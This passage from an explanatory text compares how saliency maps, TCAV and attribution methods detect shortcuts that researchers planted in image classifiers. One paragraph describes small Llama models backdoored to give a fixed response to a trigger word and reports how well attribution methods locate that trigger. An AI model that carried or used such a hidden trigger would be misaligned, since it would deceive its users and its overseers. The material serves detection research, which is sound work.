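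They used hand X-rays labelled by stage of bone development, knee X-rays labelled by severity of arthritis, and photographs of ten dog breeds. In each dataset they added one of three artefacts to the training pictures of a single class: a small text tag, a pattern of vertical stripes or a blurred background. They then tested whether each network had learned the shortcut by adding the artefact to pictures that the network had put in other classes. They called a network a shortcut model if more than 85% of these pictures switched to the artefact's class, and a normal model if fewer than 10% switched for every artefact and class.

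This makes the known answer more certain than in the caption-free test, because the artefact has to outweigh everything else in the picture. It also limits the experiment to networks that depend on a shortcut almost completely or hardly at all.

Adebayo and colleagues compared each saliency map with an ideal map that marked only the artefact. They measured the similarity with SSIM, treating 0.2 to 0.4 as weak, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high. The table shows the results for pictures that contained the tag. A good method should score high when the network relies on the tag and low when it doesn't.

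| Map | Hands, relies on tag | Hands, ignores tag | Dogs, relies on tag | Dogs, ignores tag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradients | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

The maps from all four methods resembled the ideal map even when the network ignored the tag, so looking only at networks that relied on it would make the methods seem more successful than they were. With plain gradients on dogs, the resemblance was slightly stronger when the network ignored the tag. A viewer who sees a bright tag in such a map could easily conclude, wrongly, that the network relies on it. Guided Backpropagation scored highest in every column, which fits the earlier evidence that it tends to copy conspicuous detail from the picture.

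The maps mostly missed the blurred background, even in pictures that contained it. Their similarity to the ideal map ranged from 0.13 to 0.35 across the three datasets.

An examiner who doesn't know about the tag may have only pictures without it. Adebayo and colleagues therefore compared maps from shortcut and normal networks on such pictures. For hand X-rays, the similarity was 0.75 with Guided Backpropagation and 0.35 to 0.39 with the other three methods. They conclude that the maps wouldn't warn an examiner about the tag. But by their own scale, 0.35 to 0.39 is only weak similarity, so the maps did differ. The difference might still not help an examiner who saw only one of the networks and didn't know what a normal map looked like. Two normal networks with different starting weights might also produce maps that differ this much, so comparing them would be a useful control.

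Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, criticise these measures more generally. In a test with simple shapes, they replaced the maps with noise, which scored 0.965 for similarity to the ideal map. Adebayo and colleagues had found almost no similarity between two random images. The constant in the SSIM formula may explain the difference, because it pushes the score towards 1 when the values within each map vary little. Either way, readers can't interpret an SSIM score without seeing what random maps score under the same settings.

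### TCAV and people's judgements

TCAV detected the tag and the stripes when Adebayo and colleagues supplied them as concepts, but it detected the blur less reliably, even when they supplied that concept too. It gave fewer false alarms than the maps, because it didn't indicate that normal networks relied on the artefacts.

They then left the artefacts out and tested only concepts that a radiologist would use, such as the wrist and the finger joints. The scores from shortcut and normal networks didn't differ significantly. That supports their conclusion that TCAV can't reveal a shortcut nobody tests for, though a test on a handful of concepts could miss a real difference. They also tried ACE, which cuts pictures into segments and uses those as concepts, so the user needn't name any. It isolated the tag in only 25% of the examples they checked and was ineffective for stripes and blur.

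Finally, 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model before, judged dog-breed classifiers. The researchers warned one group about possible shortcuts but not the other. People saw SmoothGrad maps, TCAV scores, the training pictures that most influenced a prediction, or only the predictions. They rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend the model. The table gives the median ratings.

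| What people saw | Normal model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Shortcut model, no warning | Shortcut model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Only people who had both a warning and TCAV scores rejected the shortcut model. Without a warning, people with explanations gave it a 3, and people who saw only predictions gave it a 4. The explanations seem to have made people more cautious without convincing them that anything was wrong. But a one-point difference may not mean much, since warned people who saw only predictions rated the shortcut model above the normal one.

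Based on these results, Adebayo and colleagues give practical advice for visible artefacts only. For a suspected tag, they recommend making maps of pictures that contain it, computed for the class it may be tied to. With TCAV, they recommend making a concept set for the tag and testing it against the same class. Both methods require the user to suspect the tag already.

### Information that people can't see

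Explanations may contain evidence of a shortcut even if people can't find it. Cardozo and colleagues trained 100 shortcut networks and 100 normal ones for each of three artefacts (a small square, a stripe and noise over the whole picture). They then trained a separate classifier to tell from an explanation which type of network had produced it. The classifier was trained on explanations from 70 networks of each type and tested on those from the other 30.

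With Integrated Gradients maps on a dataset of three-dimensional shapes, the classifier was right 98% to 100% of the time, depending on the artefact. It did almost as well on pictures that had no artefact and came from classes unrelated to it, where the researchers saw no obvious sign of a shortcut. On a dataset of flat shapes, its accuracy on such pictures was only 59% to 69%. The classifier was generally less accurate with explanations from CME, a concept method, but CME works differently from TCAV, so this result is weak evidence about TCAV.

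These results show that a map can contain information that visual inspection misses. They don't yet provide a way to find unknown shortcuts, because the classifier learned from 70 networks with the same shortcut it later had to detect. An engineer with one suspicious network doesn't have a collection like that. The classifier might also have relied on some other difference between the two groups, such as how confident their predictions were.

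### A marker in the corner

Stan Birchfield describes a simpler test in *Introduction to Computer Vision*, using a network that distinguishes cats from automobiles. He added a white square of 5 by 5 pixels to the top left corner of every automobile picture in the training set and trained a second network on the altered set. On test pictures without the square, the original network was right 86.5% of the time and the second network 63.0%. On test pictures with the square, the figures were 83.5% and 98.0%.

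He then counted how often the brightest point of a map fell inside the marker's area:

| Network | Test pictures | Plain gradients | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | With marker | 0% | 0% |
| Trained with marker | With marker | 96% | 100% |
| Trained with marker | Without marker | 56% | 92% |

The area covers 25 of the picture's 1,024 pixels, so a random point would fall there about 2% of the time. The original network's maps never peaked on the marker, which suggests that a white square doesn't attract these maps by itself. The test with hospital tags did produce false alarms, but it used a looser measure, a map's overall similarity to an ideal map. A map can highlight a tag without being brightest there.

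The 92% figure is harder to interpret because those pictures had no marker to highlight. Birchfield treats it as a successful detection. He suggests that Grad-CAM did better than plain gradients because it averages gradients over whole feature maps, which smooths out noise.

The peak is correct as a warning about the network. The network had learned to associate a white corner with "automobile", so it may treat an ordinary corner as evidence for "cat", which would explain why it did so badly on unmarked pictures. Painting the corner white would change the network's output, so a map of where changes would affect the output should highlight the corner.

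The same peak may be an error if it is read as an explanation of one unmarked picture. Grad-CAM keeps only positive evidence for the class it explains. If that class is "automobile", a peak in the corner means that something there raised the automobile score even though the marker is missing. If the class is "cat", the peak could correctly reflect the marker's absence. Separate results for each class would therefore be more informative.

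They also lack a control, which would be to run the original network on unmarked pictures. Convolutional networks can respond unusually near a picture's borders, so Grad-CAM might sometimes peak in a corner even if the network has learned no shortcut. Another useful test would be to swap a corner between two unmarked pictures. If the class score stayed the same, the corner's specific content had not contributed to it, and the map would be showing where the network has learned to detect a marker.

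An examiner who knew nothing about the marker could still notice that the maps kept peaking in the same empty corner. That pattern could also look like a software fault, so the examiner would next have to edit the corner. Birchfield writes in the preface that an AI model wrote the book from his prompts, so anyone relying on these figures should first rerun the published code.

### Building the answer into the pictures

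Researchers can also make a whole dataset whose features they control, instead of planting one shortcut. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023) did this in *FunnyBirds*, creating the cartoon birds that Pahde and colleagues used to test CAVs. Each bird has a beak, wings, feet, eyes and a tail. The designs for these parts can be combined in 2,592 ways, and 50 of the combinations serve as species. The dataset has 50,000 training pictures and 500 test pictures, with varying backgrounds, lighting and viewpoints.

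The main advantage is that a computer can redraw the same scene without the beak, leaving no gap to fill with a colour that could distort the network's prediction. The training set also includes birds with missing parts, so these pictures resemble ones the network was trained on. If the remaining parts fit several species, the training label gives each of those species equal probability.

Hesse and colleagues estimate how much each part of a bird matters by removing it and measuring the fall in the logit for the bird's species. They then add up a map's scores within each part and check whether the map ranks the parts in the same order. They also test whether the parts a map selects are enough to preserve the prediction, whether removing them changes it, and whether maps for two different species highlight the right parts of the same bird.

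The tests covered 24 combinations of network and explanation method. Every method was weak at ranking the important parts, but the methods were generally better at finding them. Integrated Gradients did best on average among the methods that work with any network. Grad-CAM and RISE tended to miss relevant parts, perhaps because their maps are coarse and the parts are small. The methods' relative performance changed from one network to another, so a result on one design may not apply to another.

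The poor rankings don't necessarily mean the maps were wrong. Some parts may be redundant, and Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that removing one part at a time treats the network as if it handled each part separately, which it may not. They also suggest that a single score per part may be too simple to describe what the network does.

### Building the answer into the network

Even with a controlled dataset, a trained network may not have learned what its designers intended. Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) avoid this problem in *XAI-Units* by setting the weights of small networks by hand. Each network has one simple behaviour, such as adding up weighted inputs or letting one input cancel another. They compare this approach to unit testing, in which programmers check one part of a program at a time.

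All seven attribution methods did well on weighted sums, but their accuracy differed on other behaviours. In some cases, one input cancels the relevance of another. For example, a patient's normal temperature may be uninformative if they have just taken a drug that reduces fever. In a hand-built network with this kind of cancellation, Integrated Gradients had an average squared error of 0.175, compared with 0.055 for Shapley value sampling, which switches inputs on in many different orders. Gradient times Input failed badly when an input of zero was important, as a heart rate of zero would be, because it multiplies the gradient by zero.

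The tests also exposed a bug in the software library Captum. DeepLIFT, another attribution method, had an error of 62.9 on a network where Lee and colleagues expected almost none. They found that Captum's version applied a correction at the wrong stage, and when they applied it at the right one, the error fell to 0. On a network without a known answer, users would probably have blamed the method or the model.

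Even when a network's formula is known, researchers must choose how to calculate the correct importance scores. Lee and colleagues did so by replacing inputs with a reference value, usually 0. This favours methods that define importance in the same way, as deletion tests do.

XAI-Units also includes trained networks. In one image test, shapes and dinosaurs appear on textured backgrounds. When every object appeared equally often on every background, Integrated Gradients placed 95% of its importance on the object for a convolutional network, but only 68% for a vision transformer. When some objects appeared mostly on particular backgrounds, the figures fell to 53% and 49%. A faithful method should show such a fall if the networks had started to use the background. The lower figure for the transformer could be due to either the importance map or the network. Lee and colleagues suspect the network,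 since a transformer can use any patch of the image.

One test on language models used two small versions of Llama, both trained to give a fixed response whenever a prompt contained a trigger word. One version responded to the trigger more reliably. For that version, removing one word at a time assigned 100% of the importance to the trigger word, while Shapley value sampling assigned it 67% and Integrated Gradients 4%. For the less reliable version, no method assigned it more than 8%. Integrated Gradients may do badly with text because it evaluates the model at points between two words, which don't correspond to any real input.

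### Whether planted shortcuts are too easy

Planted shortcuts may be easier to find than natural ones. A white square in a fixed corner is visible, separate from the object and perfectly tied to one class in training. A natural shortcut may be faint, spread across the image or only one of many things the network uses. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that results on hand-built networks may not represent performance on real ones, and Hesse and colleagues recommend testing on natural images as well.

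The experiments partly support the objection. Maps that highlighted a tag mostly missed the blur, and methods that found the trigger word in one language model barely detected it in the other. A network that uses a shortcut for a tenth of its decisions would probably be even harder to diagnose than the networks that switched class 85% of the time.

However, artificial pictures don't always make the task easier. Hesse and colleagues tried realistic backgrounds and textured parts, and the results hardly changed because the networks learned to ignore the added detail. Some natural shortcuts are also as conspicuous as planted ones. For example, the copyright tags in the horse photographs were small, separate from the horse and usually in the same corner.

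Planted shortcuts are therefore more useful for ruling methods out than for approving them. A method that misses an obvious marker is unlikely to find a subtler one, but one that passes may still miss subtler markers. Researchers can make a pass more convincing by weakening the shortcut until the method fails. Birchfield suggests shrinking the marker to 2 by 2 pixels or changing it from white to pale grey. They could also move it around or add it to only some of the pictures in the class. At each step they need to confirm that the network still uses the marker, because a method can't detect a shortcut that the network hasn't learned.

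### When the checks disagree

Disagreement between checks on an ordinary network is a reason to run another test, but the tester should first confirm that each result differs from its random control. For example, a flat ablation curve and a high TCAV score don't conflict if a random concept scores just as high.

The tester should also check whether the curve plots logits or probabilities. Suppose a network with two classes gives a logit of 12 for "zebra" and 0 for "horse". Removing the stripes halves the zebra logit to 6, but the probability of "zebra" only falls from 0.99999 to 0.998. A curve of probabilities would look flat, although the stripes contributed half of the logit.

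A TCAV score needs similar care when the tester removes a concept from real pictures, for example by painting over a zebra's stripes, because the edit may leave traces that the network can still detect. The tester can check for these by running the edited pictures through the linear classifier used to make the CAV. If it still classifies them as striped, the removal hasn't worked.

| Disagreement | Likely cause | Next test |
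|---|---|---|
| Sensible map, flat deletion curve | The probability is close to 1 and hides a large fall in the logit | Plot the logit |
| | Other parts of the picture provide the same evidence | Remove those parts too, then see whether the highlighted part alone restores the score |
| | The replacement leaves the evidence in place or adds new evidence | Repeat with a different kind of replacement, alongside random rankings |
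| | The map outlines the object, but the network uses something else | Randomise the network's weights and compare the maps, then remove the background instead of the object |
| Steep deletion curve, strange map | The network relies on a shortcut | Remove the suspected feature from pictures that have it and add it to pictures that don't |
| | The removed area damages the picture because of its shape | Remove random areas of the same size and smoothness |
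| | The explanation method looks for pixels whose removal lowers the score, whether or not the network used them | Use a replacement that the method didn't use to make the map |
| High TCAV score, no effect when the concept is removed | The CAV represents another concept that often appears with the named one | Balance the concept pictures, then test the other concept separately |
| | The class score rises for most pictures, but only by a tiny amount | Examine the size of the derivatives and take larger steps along the CAV |
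| | The network has other evidence for the class | Add the concept to pictures where the class score is low |
| | The edit didn't fully remove the concept | Check whether the concept's linear classifier still detects it |
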